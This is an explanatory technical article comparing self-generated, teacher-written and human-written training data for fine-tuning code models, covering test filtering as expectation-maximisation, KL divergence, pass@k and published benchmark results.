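# Self-generated versus external training data for code models under distribution shift

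## What are self-generated and external training data, and what can shift?

A code model is a language model that writes computer programs, usually from a description in ordinary language. Developers first train it on a very large body of text and source code, then often fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of programming problems paired with solutions. Solutions written by people or by another model are external data. That other model, usually a stronger one, is called the teacher, and the model in training is the student. Developers can also sample solutions from the model they are about to train, which are called self-generated data. They can run each sampled program on tests and keep the ones that pass, a step called test filtering.

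A small invented example shows how the sources can differ. The task is to return the integers that two lists have in common, without repeats and in ascending order. A programmer might write:

```python
def common(a, b):
    return sorted(set(a) & set(b))
```

A teacher model might add type hints and a line of documentation:

```python
def common(a: list[int], b: list[int]) -> list[int]:
    """Return the sorted distinct integers found in both lists."""
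    seen = set(b)
    return sorted({x for x in a if x in seen})
```

The student, unaided, might produce a plain loop:

```python
def common(a, b):
    result = []
    for x in a:
        if x in b and x not in result:
            result.append(x)
    result.sort()
    return result
```

All three programs return the same answer for every pair of integer lists, so they pass or fail the same tests. They are still quite different as training data, because fine-tuning trains the model on a program's text, not its behaviour.

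### How a code model writes and learns

A model handles text as tokens, short pieces such as `return`, `(` or part of a variable name. Given a problem $x$ and the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole program $y$ with $N$ tokens is the product of these:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. Sampling a program means drawing one token at random according to the probabilities, appending it, and repeating until the program ends. The model therefore gives different programs for the same problem, some right and some wrong.

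A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how random the draws are. It raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to one. If two candidate tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.94 and 0.06, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 0.67 and 0.33. Many experiments add nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total, such as 0.95.

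Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts $\theta$ so that the given solutions become more probable. For one solution the loss, the quantity that training lowers, is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A token with probability 0.99 adds 0.01 to the sum, while one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Training raises a target token's raw score in proportion to one minus its probability, so improbable tokens cause most of the change. If the student in the example nearly always writes loops, the `&` in the programmer's version will change its parameters much more than any token in the loop. The loss has no term for correctness, so tests affect SFT only through the choice of solutions for the training set.

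### Measuring the distance: perplexity and KL divergence

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss above. A value of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of one, and a value of 2 means that it was, on average, as uncertain as someone guessing between two equally likely tokens. KL divergence compares whole distributions. For a source with distribution $q$ and a model with distribution $p$, it is

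$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

and it equals zero when the two are the same.

Suppose that the list problem has only three solutions, each a single token long, and that the three sources choose among them with these invented probabilities:

| Source | Loop | Comprehension | Set operator | Perplexity under the student | KL from source to student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
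| Student | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.23 | 0 |
| Teacher | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 3.48 | 0.19 |
| People | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 6.69 | 1.00 |

For people the KL sum is 0.1 log(0.1/0.7) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.2) + 0.6 log(0.6/0.1), which is 1.00 with natural logarithms. Swapping the two distributions gives 1.10, so a reported KL value has to include the direction.

The logarithm of perplexity is the source's entropy, which measures its variety, plus its KL divergence from the student. Low perplexity can therefore mean that the data are close to the model's distribution, or only that they vary little. SFT cannot change the entropy of a fixed source, so it reduces only the KL term. For self-generated data sampled at temperature 1 without filtering, the KL term starts at zero and the gradients from individual samples cancel on average. If the data are filtered by tests or sampled at a different temperature, the gradients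 no longer cancel.

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, measured the perplexity of answers to MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, under Llama 3 8B Instruct. Human answers averaged 4.83, the model's rephrasings of those answers averaged 1.69, and answers that the model sampled itself, filtered for correctness, averaged 1.16. Some of that last drop comes from the sampling temperature of 0.7, which favours tokens that already have a high probability under the model, but the order is what one would expect and the overall gap is large.

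Code written by models and code written by people may differ in more than style. *Coding Triangle* (2025) compared programs by their results on each test case and reports a marked shift between models' solutions and people's. The comparison includes incorrect programs, so part of the shift is in which test cases the programs fail.

### Tests, pass@k and the benchmarks

The pass rate of a problem is the probability that a program sampled from the model passes the problem's tests. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled programs does, or $1-(1-r)^k$ for a pass rate $r$. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex model, gives three example problems on which Codex had pass rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. At a pass rate of 0.005, a hundred samples contain at least one correct program about 39% of the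 time.

Since nobody knows the true pass rate, researchers estimate pass@k by drawing $n$ samples, counting the $c$ that pass, and computing

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

which is the chance that $k$ programs picked from the $n$ include a correct one. With ten samples, two of them correct, pass@3 comes to 0.53. Putting the observed rate of 0.2 into the simpler formula gives 0.49, and that shortcut is too low on average. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem. They also found that the best temperature depends on $k$: for one mid-sized Codex model it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A single attempt has to be reliable, while a hundred attempts profit from variety, and a training set can improve one at the expense of the other.

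Tests can also pass a wrong program, which is called a false positive. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, describe a program that ChatGPT wrote for almost the same list problem as above. It sorted the common elements and then converted them to a set, which does not keep their order. The program still passed every test in the original benchmark, so test filtering would have kept it.

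Five benchmarks, each a set of problems with tests, recur in the experiments:

- HumanEval+ tests whether a model can complete 164 hand-written Python functions. The problems are those of HumanEval, from Chen and colleagues; Liu and colleagues raised the average number of tests per problem from 9.6 to 764.
- MBPP, from Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, tests beginner-level Python on 974 short tasks with three tests each. MBPP+, the version with added tests, has 378 tasks and about 105 tests per task, according to *CodeChat-Eval* (2026).
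- APPS tests problem-solving from introductory to competition level. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021) took its 10,000 problems from coding websites, together with 232,421 human solutions, and put half of the problems aside for testing.
- LiveCodeBench tests models on contest problems with known release dates. Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, recorded the dates so that researchers could pick problems newer than a model's training data.
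- SWE-bench tests repairs to real software. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected 2,294 issues from 12 Python projects on GitHub, and a model's change counts as a success if the project's own tests then pass.

Some of these benchmarks are no longer useful for measuring the strongest models. Vals AI's archived *LiveCodeBench* leaderboard listed a top score of 90.52% on September 1, 2026, and the company no longer runs the benchmark on new models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines a 500-problem subset of SWE-bench that software engineers had checked by hand. OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models did not reliably solve and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Every frontier model it tested could also reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts from memory.

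Earlier exposure to the problems does less damage when comparing two training sets. Both runs can start from the same model, often a small one with room to improve, so the exposure raises both scores. The effect does not cancel out completely, because a model that has memorised a human solution can also sample it, which puts human code in its self-generated data.

### Three things that "distribution shift" can mean

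In machine learning, distribution shift usually means that the data a model is used on differ from its training data. In work on code models, the term covers three separate differences.

Data-model shift is the difference between the training solutions and what the model would write for the same problems. Perplexity and KL divergence measure it. The shift exists before training starts and depends on both the model and the data, since a program that is improbable under one model may be probable under another.

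Task shift is the difference between the problems a model is trained on and those it meets later, and it comes in many kinds. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *CodeS*, trained classifiers to recognise which problem a program solves, then varied the test programs. On one set of Python contest entries, a small neural network lost 0.06 percentage points of accuracy when the test programs came from new programmers, 4.87 points when they came from a later period, and 36.46 points when they used a different mix of tokens. The loss depended heavily on the kind of shift, but these models classified code and did not write it, so the figures are weak evidence about code generation. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) treats two kinds of shift separately: a change of benchmark, from algorithmic puzzles to practical tasks that call software libraries, and a change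 of programming language.

A training set can have a small data-model shift and a large task shift, or the reverse. For example, a model fine-tuned on its own solutions to contest problems has a small data-model shift but may still face a large task shift when a user asks it to repair a website. Self-generation can also cause task shift if the model makes up the problems too. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) studied training in which a generator plants bugs and a fixer repairs them. Unit tests confirmed that each bug broke something, but could not check whether it resembled the bugs people make. The fixer got better at repairing bugs written by language models and worse at repairing bugs written by people.

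The remaining difference concerns agents, which are models that work on a task in many steps. *SWE-bench Verified*, from the research group Epoch AI, describes a typical set-up in which the model takes one action, such as running a command or editing a file, receives the output, and then takes the next. The full record of actions and results is a trajectory. A student trained on a teacher's trajectories learns only from situations that the teacher's actions led to. If the student opens the wrong file or breaks a working test, it may face a situation that those trajectories do not contain, and its errors can compound. Writing a single program carries a milder form of the same risk, because every token depends on the tokens before it.

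### From human code to self-generated code

Codex was trained in 2021 on 159 GB of human-written Python files from GitHub. With one sample per problem, it solved 28.8% of HumanEval, and a version further fine-tuned on correct standalone functions solved 37.7%. In *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*, Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai (2022) had models write programming puzzles and solutions, ran the solutions to check them, and improved the same models by fine-tuning them on the puzzles and solutions that passed.

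Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023), in *Code Llama*, brought test filtering into the training of a widely available family of models from Meta. They preferred it to human feedback because professional programmers are expensive. The recipe had five steps:

1. Prompt Llama 2 70B, a general language model, for 62,000 interview-style programming questions.
2. Remove exact duplicates, which leaves about 52,000.
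3. Prompt Code Llama 7B to write unit tests for each question.
4. Prompt the same 7B model for ten Python solutions to each question.
5. Run the solutions on the tests and keep the first one that passes.

About 14,000 questions ended up with a solution, roughly a quarter of those left after step 2. The 7B model wrote both the tests and the programs, so a misreading of the question could appear in both and go unnoticed. The data were self-generated only for the 7B model. Rozière and colleagues also used them to train larger versions, with the smaller model as the teacher.

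They also trained models without this set. On MBPP, with three worked examples in the prompt, the set raised the 7B model from 43.4% to 44.4% and the 13B model from 46.2% to 49.4%. Without worked examples, the 7B model barely changed (37.6% to 37.4%), while the 13B model rose from 20.4% to 40.2%. The researchers attribute much of the gain without examples to the answer format, which models trained without the set sometimes failed to follow, so the 13B model's jump is weak evidence of better programming. The 7B model's one-point gain with examples could be chance on a benchmark of this size.

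Later recipes have diverged in who writes the solutions and whether anything checks them. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025), strong teacher models write both the solutions and the unit tests for a 7B student. *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026) uses no teacher or tests, and the model trains on one raw sample of its own per problem, whether or not it is correct. A difference in results between these recipes could therefore come from either the source of the solutions or the checking.

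## What does test filtering do to the distribution of a model's own programs?

For each problem, test filtering removes the failing programs and leaves the passing ones in their original proportions. Across problems, it fills the training set mostly with solutions to the problems the model already solves most often.

### The procedure

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, gave the procedure a general form and tried it on Google's PaLM 2 models. For code they used the 2,342 introductory training problems in APPS. One round has five steps:

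1. Sample $n$ programs for each problem from the current model. Singh and colleagues took 64, at temperature 0.7, and drew each token from the 40 most probable.
2. Run every program on the problem's tests.
3. Discard the programs that fail.
4. Keep at most a fixed number for each problem, in this case 10.
5. Fine-tune on the programs that are left, with the problem as the input and the program as the target.

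Each further round repeats the procedure from step 1, with the fine-tuned model writing the programs. Step 5 starts from the original model in every round, to limit how far training moves the model away from it. The Code Llama recipe, with ten samples and a cap of one, amounts to one round of this procedure for the 7B model.

### Filtering as expectation-maximisation

Singh and colleagues derived the procedure from expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for fitting a model when part of what produced the data is hidden. Here the event to explain is that the tests pass, and the hidden part is the program. Let $r(x,y)$ be 1 if program $y$ passes the tests of problem $x$ and 0 if it fails. The model's pass rate on the problem is then

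$$Z_\theta(x) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

The aim is to raise $\log Z_\theta(x)$, but the sum runs over every possible program, so nobody can compute it directly. EM brings in a second distribution over programs, $q$, and works with a lower bound:

$$\log Z_\theta(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[\log r(x,y)] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

The bound follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. If $q$ gives any probability to a failing program, the first term is minus infinity. If $q$ contains only passing programs, the first term is zero and the bound is just $-\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta)$. EM pushes the bound up in two alternating steps:

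- The E-step holds the model fixed and looks for the best $q$. The answer is the model's own distribution with the failing programs removed, so sampling and filtering carry out this step.
- The M-step holds $q$ fixed and changes the model to reduce $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta)$. SFT reduces this same divergence, as *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also shows, so ordinary SFT on the filtered programs carries out this step.

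After the E-step the bound equals $\log Z_\theta(x)$, so if the M-step raises the bound, the new pass rate must be higher than the old one. This is the theoretical reason to expect filtering to work, but it applies only to the training problems. It also assumes that there are enough samples to represent $q$ and that fine-tuning reduces the divergence.

Reinforcement learning can use the same signal, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. But standard reinforcement learning samples new programs from the model as it changes, while the EM version samples them once per round from a fixed model. This makes the EM version easier to run on very large models.

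### The closest passing distribution

For a single problem, write $p(y)$ for the model's distribution and $Z$ for its pass rate. Filtering produces

$$q^*(y) = \frac{p(y)\,[y \text{ passes}]}{Z}$$

where the bracket is 1 for a passing program and 0 for a failing one. Every passing program has its probability multiplied by the same number, $1/Z$. The divergence from the model is therefore easy to compute:

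$$\mathrm{KL}(q^* \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q^*(y) \log \frac{q^*(y)}{p(y)} = \log \frac{1}{Z}$$

Now take any other distribution $q$ that contains only passing programs, such as the solutions of a teacher model or of human programmers. Splitting the ratio $q/p$ into $(q/q^*)\,(q^*/p)$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{q^*(y)} + \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q^*(y)}{p(y)} = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q^*) + \log \frac{1}{Z}$$

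KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So the model's own filtered output, $q^*$, is the closest source of passing programs to the model, and any other source $q$ is further away by exactly $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q^*)$. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove this as a lemma in *RL's Razor*, which studies why some kinds of training cause less forgetting.

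The list problem from the introduction can serve as an example. Suppose that a weaker model solves it a quarter of the time, with these invented probabilities:

| Program | Model | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Correct loop | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Correct comprehension | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Correct set operator | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| All wrong programs | 0.75 | 0 |

With $Z = 0.25$, the KL divergence of the filtered distribution from the model's is $\log 4$, or about 1.39 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural). This is the total for a whole program, so a 50-token program would average less than 0.03 nats per token.

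Now suppose the training set instead contains only one outside solution, the programmer's set operator. All the probability is on that program, so the divergence is its negative log-probability, $-\log 0.03$, or 3.51 nats. Of this, 1.39 nats come from requiring programs to pass the tests, and the other 2.12 nats come from allowing only the set operator.

The same arithmetic applies to a single program that the model wrote itself. If the training set contains one filtered sample for this problem, that sample's negative log-probability averages 2.30 nats, which is between 1.39 and 3.51. The 1.39 figure describes the whole filtered distribution, and a training set approaches it only with many samples. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) warn that a model trained on a finite pool of filtered samples can overfit to that pool.

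The gap is much wider for programs of realistic length. At the average perplexities that Wu and colleagues measured on MBPP, a 40-token solution has a negative log-probability of about 63 nats if a person wrote it and 6 nats if the model did.

Training a model only to pass a filter, without keeping it close to its original distribution, can change its programs in other ways. In *Energy-Based Models for Code Generation under Compilability Constraints*, Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2021) trained a small GPT-2 model on Python functions and used a filter that checked only whether a function was valid Python. The model passed 56% of the time, so the filtered distribution was 0.58 nats from the model's own. When they used reinforcement learning with a reward for valid code, the share of valid functions rose quickly, but most of the functions shrank to a single line. They also trained the model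 towards the filtered distribution by weighting samples according to their probability under it. This also raised the share of valid functions, but it kept the original model's variety and made the functions only slightly shorter.

### Limits of the result

The minimum-distance result holds for one problem and one prompt at a time. It also assumes sampling at temperature 1 with every token available. At any other setting, filtering gives the passing distribution closest to the altered sampling distribution, which is not quite the model's own. At the temperature of 0.7 that Singh and colleagues used, and with each program in the table treated as a single choice, the loop's share of the passing programs would rise from 60% to about 70% and the set operator's would fall from 12% to 7%. The divergence would rise only from 1.39 to 1.41 nats, but such differences can add up over the tokens of a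 long program. Singh and colleagues also limited sampling to 40 candidate tokens at each step, which completely excludes any program that needs a less probable token at some point.

A program can pass the tests and still be wrong. The derivation works for any yes-or-no filter, including one that accepts every valid line of Python. It therefore applies to wrong programs that pass, and filtering raises their probability by the same factor $1/Z$ as that of correct ones.

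Data can be close to the model's own distribution and still teach it little. On a problem with a pass rate of 90%, the filtered distribution is only 0.11 nats from the model's, so the model has little to learn from it. Filtering also leaves the model's preferences among passing programs unchanged. In the example, the loop is five times as likely as the set operator both before and after filtering, so a developer who wants the model to use the set operator needs data that are further from the model's distribution. The mathematics identifies which passing data require the smallest change to the model, but finding out whether a larger change would be better requires experiments.

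Training also does not reach the target exactly. A model that matched $q^*$ would pass every time, and real models do not. Kruszewski and colleagues studied this on formal mathematical proofs, where the proof checker Lean plays the part of the tests. They trained a 7B model on about 10,000 problems and tested it on 200 others, with these results:

| Training | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
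| Before training | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| Minimising KL from the filtered distribution to the model | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning | 70.0% | 81.0% |

The second row uses the same divergence as SFT on filtered samples. This divergence penalises the model heavily for giving too little probability to any passing proof, and less for leaving some probability on failing ones. That fits the table, where the model kept its range of proofs but gained less on a single attempt than with GRPO. The rise from 86.5% to 88.0% is only three problems, so it is safer to say coverage held steady than that it improved. Kruszewski and colleagues drew new samples throughout training, so a fixed pool of filtered proofs could do worse. They also did not test code.

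Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, repeating the two EM steps makes the model converge to a distribution whose programs always pass the tests. Of all such distributions the model can represent, it is the one closest to the starting model. Their proof assumes that the possible models form an exponential family, a mathematically convenient class, and they note that neural networks do not form one in general. The theorem therefore describes a tendency for real code models, not a guaranteed result.

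### Easy problems crowd out hard ones

So far the calculations have been for one problem at a time. A training set pools many problems, and each one contributes passing programs in proportion to its pass rate. Take four problems with 64 samples each and a cap of 10:

| Pass rate | Expected passes | Share without a cap | Expected number kept | Share with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 57.6 | 74% | 10 | 48% |
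| 30% | 19.2 | 25% | about 10 | 48% |
| 1% | 0.64 | 1% | 0.64 | 3% |
| 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

Without a cap, the easiest problem takes up about three quarters of the training set. Singh and colleagues introduced their cap for this reason, and it gives the two easier problems the same number of programs. If the kept programs are chosen at random from those that passed, the cap leaves the proportions within each problem unchanged. The cap does very little for the hard problems. The problem with a 1% pass rate has a 53% chance of having no passing program, in which case it disappears from the training set along with the unsolved one.

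The weighting also changes the objective in the EM argument. If every passing program goes into the pool, the procedure is EM for the average pass rate over all problems. If every problem has equal weight, it is EM for the average log pass rate, so a rise from 1% to 2% counts as much as a rise from 45% to 90%. A cap on the number of programs per problem gives an objective somewhere between the two.

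This bias is large in real data sets. *DART-Math* (2024) examined a set of mathematics solutions produced by rejection sampling from the training problems of MATH, a competition benchmark. The hardest of the five difficulty levels originally had the most problems, but filtering removed more than half of them, and the level supplied only 10.5% of the solutions. Current models could probably solve many of the missing problems, since the models in the same work, with enough attempts, found a correct answer to more than 99% of a set of MATH test problems.

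The loss can be just as large in code. In *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) sampled 30 programs for every MBPP task from CodeGen-Mono 6.1B, an open code model. About a third of the tasks (321) had no correct program, so test filtering would have dropped them. To recover some of these tasks, people wrote comments on what was wrong with a failed program, and a second copy of the model, fine-tuned to use such comments, tried to repair it. This gave a correct program for 61% of 128 tasks that the original model had never solved. The repaired programs also included fewer with a perplexity of at least 100 than MBPP's human solutions did, so they added new solutions while staying fairly close to the model's own distribution.

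One can also draw more samples for problems where passes are rare. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026), which studies mathematics, gives harder problems many more attempts, for example 2, 10 and 100 at three levels of difficulty. At a pass rate of 1%, the chance of at least one success is 63% with 100 attempts and 47% with 64, but more attempts don't help if the pass rate is zero.

However, the hardest problems may not be the best use of those samples. *HS-STaR* (2025) sorted reasoning problems into easy ones, very hard ones and ones at the edge of the model's ability. Training only on the problems at the edge did 0.2% better than training on all of them, while training only on the easy or only on the very hard ones did clearly worse. The training method compared better and worse answers, so these results may not carry over fully to SFT. Singh and colleagues similarly found that gains in mathematics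 were largest on problems the original model solved between 25% and 75% of the time.

Another way to keep hard problems in the training set is to show the model the right answer and ask it for a solution that leads there. Singh and colleagues tried this in early experiments and got many more solutions with the right answer but wrong reasoning.

### Gibbs Fine-Tuning

*GiFT* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different imbalance, among the solutions to a single problem. A problem description is only one way to state what the programmer wants, and its wording makes a model much more likely to write some correct programs than others. The paper's method, Gibbs Fine-Tuning, varies the description as well as the code. It is named after Gibbs sampling, a statistical technique that explores two linked quantities by drawing each in turn while holding the other fixed.

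For each problem, the model writes three programs from the original description, and one that passes the tests is selected. The model then summarises this program in words, writes three new programs from the summary, and so on for 20 rounds. If none of the three passes, the model writes the next summary from the previous round's program. The training data pairs every passing program with the original description and leaves out the summaries.

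The method then chooses eight programs per problem and repeats some if there are fewer than eight. Every problem with at least one passing program therefore has the same weight, including the hard ones, although a hard problem may contribute the same program eight times. The choice among a problem's programs favours those with high perplexity, through the weight

$$w_j \propto \exp(\mathrm{ppl}(y_j)/T), \qquad T = 2$$

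This preference is mild, since a program with a perplexity of 2.0 is about one and a half times as likely to be chosen as one with a perplexity of 1.2. Li and colleagues found that $T = 5$ worked even better and took this as support for favouring rare programs more strongly, but in their formula a larger positive $T$ makes the weights more equal.

In tests on DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and Code Llama 7B with three random seeds, Gibbs Fine-Tuning had reported gains over ordinary test filtering of 1.2% on MBPP+, 2.3% on CodeInsight (practical questions from Stack Overflow), and 9.8% on APPS+ (a cleaned version of APPS). Both methods used eight programs per problem, so equal weighting of problems cannot explain the difference. The extra variety is a more likely cause. On MBPP+, programs for the same problem resembled each other less under Gibbs Fine-Tuning than under ordinary filtering.

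The main comparison was not quite even, because Gibbs Fine-Tuning selected from its own samples in addition to the 60 per problem used for ordinary filtering, and it also required writing summaries. It still beat ordinary filtering in a separate test on DeepSeek-Coder without the added samples. The size of the gain on APPS+ is less certain than its direction, because the introductory part of that test set has only 90 problems.

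Asking the model to reword the description worked less well. In the first round, 53.7% of the programs written from the original MBPP descriptions passed, but only 24.6% of those written from reworded ones did. For the interview-level problems of APPS+, the figures were 3.2% and 0.4%. Li and colleagues found that the reworded descriptions often contained errors or left information out. Summaries of a program gave better results than rewordings, probably because the model was summarizing working code. Adding the preference for high perplexity to ordinary filtering made little difference, perhaps because that pool contained few unusual programs.

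These results bear on the minimum-distance argument because the passing data closest to the model were not the most useful in this case. Programs written from other descriptions and then chosen for high perplexity trained better models than ordinary filtered samples did, even though the same model wrote both sets. The chosen programs do not follow $q^*$ for the original description, so by the identity above they must lie further from the model than the ordinary samples do.

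## Does self-generated data train better coders than human-written solutions?

In most comparisons so far, a code model trained on model-written solutions has scored higher than the same model trained on human ones. The advantage is large on short exercises and small on new contest problems. However, the model-written solutions usually came from a stronger model, so only a few experiments directly test self-generated data.

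### Ten solutions against one

Singh and colleagues made the first large comparison, using the test-filtered APPS programs described earlier. Training on these programs raised the score on APPS test problems by 5.6 percentage points for the smaller PaLM 2-S* and 6.4 points for PaLM 2-L. Most of the gain came in the first round. Fine-tuning on human solutions gave clearly lower scores, especially for PaLM 2-L, though they show the size of that gap only in a chart.

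The comparison favours the model because it could supply up to ten programs per problem, while human data typically include one. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this is not entirely fair. APPS contains an average of about 23 human solutions per problem, so they should have been able to compare several solutions from each source.

The researchers ran a control with equal numbers of human and model-written solutions, but on mathematics. They took about 5,000 MATH questions that had at least one correct model-written solution, then trained one model on a human solution to each question and another on a randomly chosen correct model-written solution. The model-written solutions gave the better score, and the full procedure, with many solutions per question and three rounds, scored higher still. Quantity therefore explains part of the advantage in mathematics, but not all of it. The result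 may not carry over to code, because a person writing out a mathematical solution can skip steps, while a program must contain every step to run.

The numbers are even less equal in the experiment by Haluptzok and colleagues, who used programming puzzles, which are Python functions that return `True` when given a correct answer. One generated puzzle checks whether a number plus 50,000 equals 174,653, and its solution returns 174,653 − 50,000. Running the puzzle on the solution's output shows whether the solution is right.

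The open model GPT-Neo 2.7B wrote new puzzles in the style of human ones and made 128 attempts at each. Haluptzok and colleagues kept up to eight correct solutions per puzzle and fine-tuned the model on them. They also trained it on puzzles and solutions from two smaller GPT-Neo models and from Codex, and then tried each version on 228 held-out puzzles:

| Training set | Solutions | Checked by running | Pass@100 |
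|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 7.5% |
| Human puzzles, Codex solutions | 635 | Yes | 10.5% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 1 million | Yes | 15.4% |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 1 million | Yes | 18.9% |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B (self-generated) | 1 million | Yes | 20.6% |
| Codex | 1 million | No | 21.5% |
| Codex | 1 million | Yes | 38.2% |

Haluptzok and colleagues label the 635-solution set "Human", but people wrote only its puzzles. The other sets are also about 1,600 times larger, so the low score of the model trained on this one is not evidence against human solutions. The experiment gives better evidence that checking the data helps. Training on Codex data raised the untrained model's score by 14.0 points without checking and 30.7 with it. The model also nearly tripled its score by training on its own checked data, which worked about as well as unchecked data from the much larger Codex.

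### One solution per problem

Gupta, Nandwani and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Self-to-Supervised Fine-Tuning for Generalization in Large Language Models*, came close to running the equal-numbers control on code. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B Instruct on MBPP with one solution for each task, chosen as follows:

1. The model attempts the task, and if its program is correct, that program goes into the training set.
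2. If it is wrong, the model sees the human solution and rephrases it. A correct rephrasing goes into the training set.
3. If the rephrasing is wrong too, the human solution goes in unchanged.

The resulting set was 30.2% the model's own programs, 32.4% rephrasings and 37.4% human originals. The model solved 22.2% of the test tasks before training, 32.8% after training on human solutions alone, and 39.4% after training on the combined set. An earlier method that relies on rephrased human solutions reached 35.8%.

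Each task supplied one solution regardless of source, so the number of solutions cannot explain these differences. The mixture also keeps the hard tasks that test filtering would drop. The result supports using the model's own programs where they are correct and human-written ones elsewhere. It does not show how well the model's own programs would do alone, because they made up less than a third of the set.

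*I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (Ren, Wu and Liu, 2024) compares training on human solutions to 374 MBPP tasks with training on solutions from two stronger models. Mistral 7B Instruct solved 27.6% of the 500 test tasks after training on human solutions, 35.4% after training on GPT-4's and 37.0% after training on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. For Llama 2 13B Chat, the corresponding scores were 20.0%, 20.2% and 20.4%, so model-written solutions added only one or two solved tasks. The advantage of model-written code therefore depends on the student model as well as the data.

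Comparing scores between experiments is risky. Both teams fine-tuned Mistral 7B Instruct on human MBPP solutions, but one got 32.8% and the other 27.6%. That difference is nearly as large as the gains either team found from changing the source of the solutions.

Ren and colleagues also trained Mistral on its own correct answers, though only for mathematics and commonsense questions. The model scored 44.9% on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), against 43.4% when trained on human answers, and 25.7% against 20.6% on competition algebra. On multiple-choice commonsense questions, however, it scored only 58.6%, against 68.0% with human answers. Many of its own answers gave the right option but used unsound reasoning, which the filter did not detect.

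### Is the advantage due to familiarity?

Ren and colleagues propose that a model learns better from answers that are already familiar to it, and they measure familiarity by perplexity before training. Singh and colleagues had similarly suggested that model-written solutions are closer to the model's distribution.

An example from Gupta and colleagues shows how large the difference in familiarity can be. The task is to add two lists with Python's `map` function. The human solution stores the result in a variable and then converts it to a list, while Mistral's does both in one line. Mistral assigns a log-probability of −84.3 to the human program and −36.6 to its own, which makes its own more than $10^{20}$ times as probable. Part of the difference comes from length, but the two programs work in nearly the same way.

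Improbable tokens cause most of the change in a model during SFT. So if a human solution differs from the model's own mainly in variable names and layout, much of the training will go toward those differences and less toward how to solve the problem.

To test the idea, Ren and colleagues made training answers that stayed close to a model's own. They took a first attempt from Mistral or Llama 2 and had GPT-4 correct any mistakes with as few changes as possible. These are the results for Mistral on code:

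| Source of the training solutions | MBPP perplexity | MBPP tokens per solution | MBPP score | HumanEval perplexity | HumanEval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 7.78 | 72 | 27.6% | 5.69 | 32.3% |
| GPT-4 | 3.42 | 79 | 35.4% | 4.71 | 36.6% |
| Mistral, corrected by GPT-4 | 2.82 | 64 | 35.4% | 2.21 | 40.9% |
| Llama 2, corrected by GPT-4 | 4.55 | 55 | 36.4% | 2.45 | 42.7% |

Training on human solutions, which had the highest perplexity, gave the lowest score on both benchmarks, as the hypothesis predicts. The pattern is weaker among the model-written sets. Mistral's own corrected programs had the lowest perplexity for it, but it scored slightly higher after training on Llama 2's. The differences were only five tasks on MBPP and three on HumanEval, so they could be chance. Llama 2's result on MBPP is a clearer problem for the hypothesis. GPT-4's solutions had a lower perplexity than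 human ones (3.33 against 4.74), but training on them made almost no difference to the score.

There are several rival explanations:

- **More data.** Ren and colleagues used the same questions with one answer each, which rules this out for their main comparisons.
- **More explicit steps.** This is a common explanation for gains in mathematics. When GPT-4 expanded the human algebra answers into detailed steps, Mistral scored 22.3%, compared with 20.6% for the original human answers and 30.2% for GPT-4's own, shorter answers. Extra detail therefore accounts for little of the gain in algebra. It is an even less likely explanation on MBPP, where both corrected sets were shorter than the human solutions and still gave much better scores.
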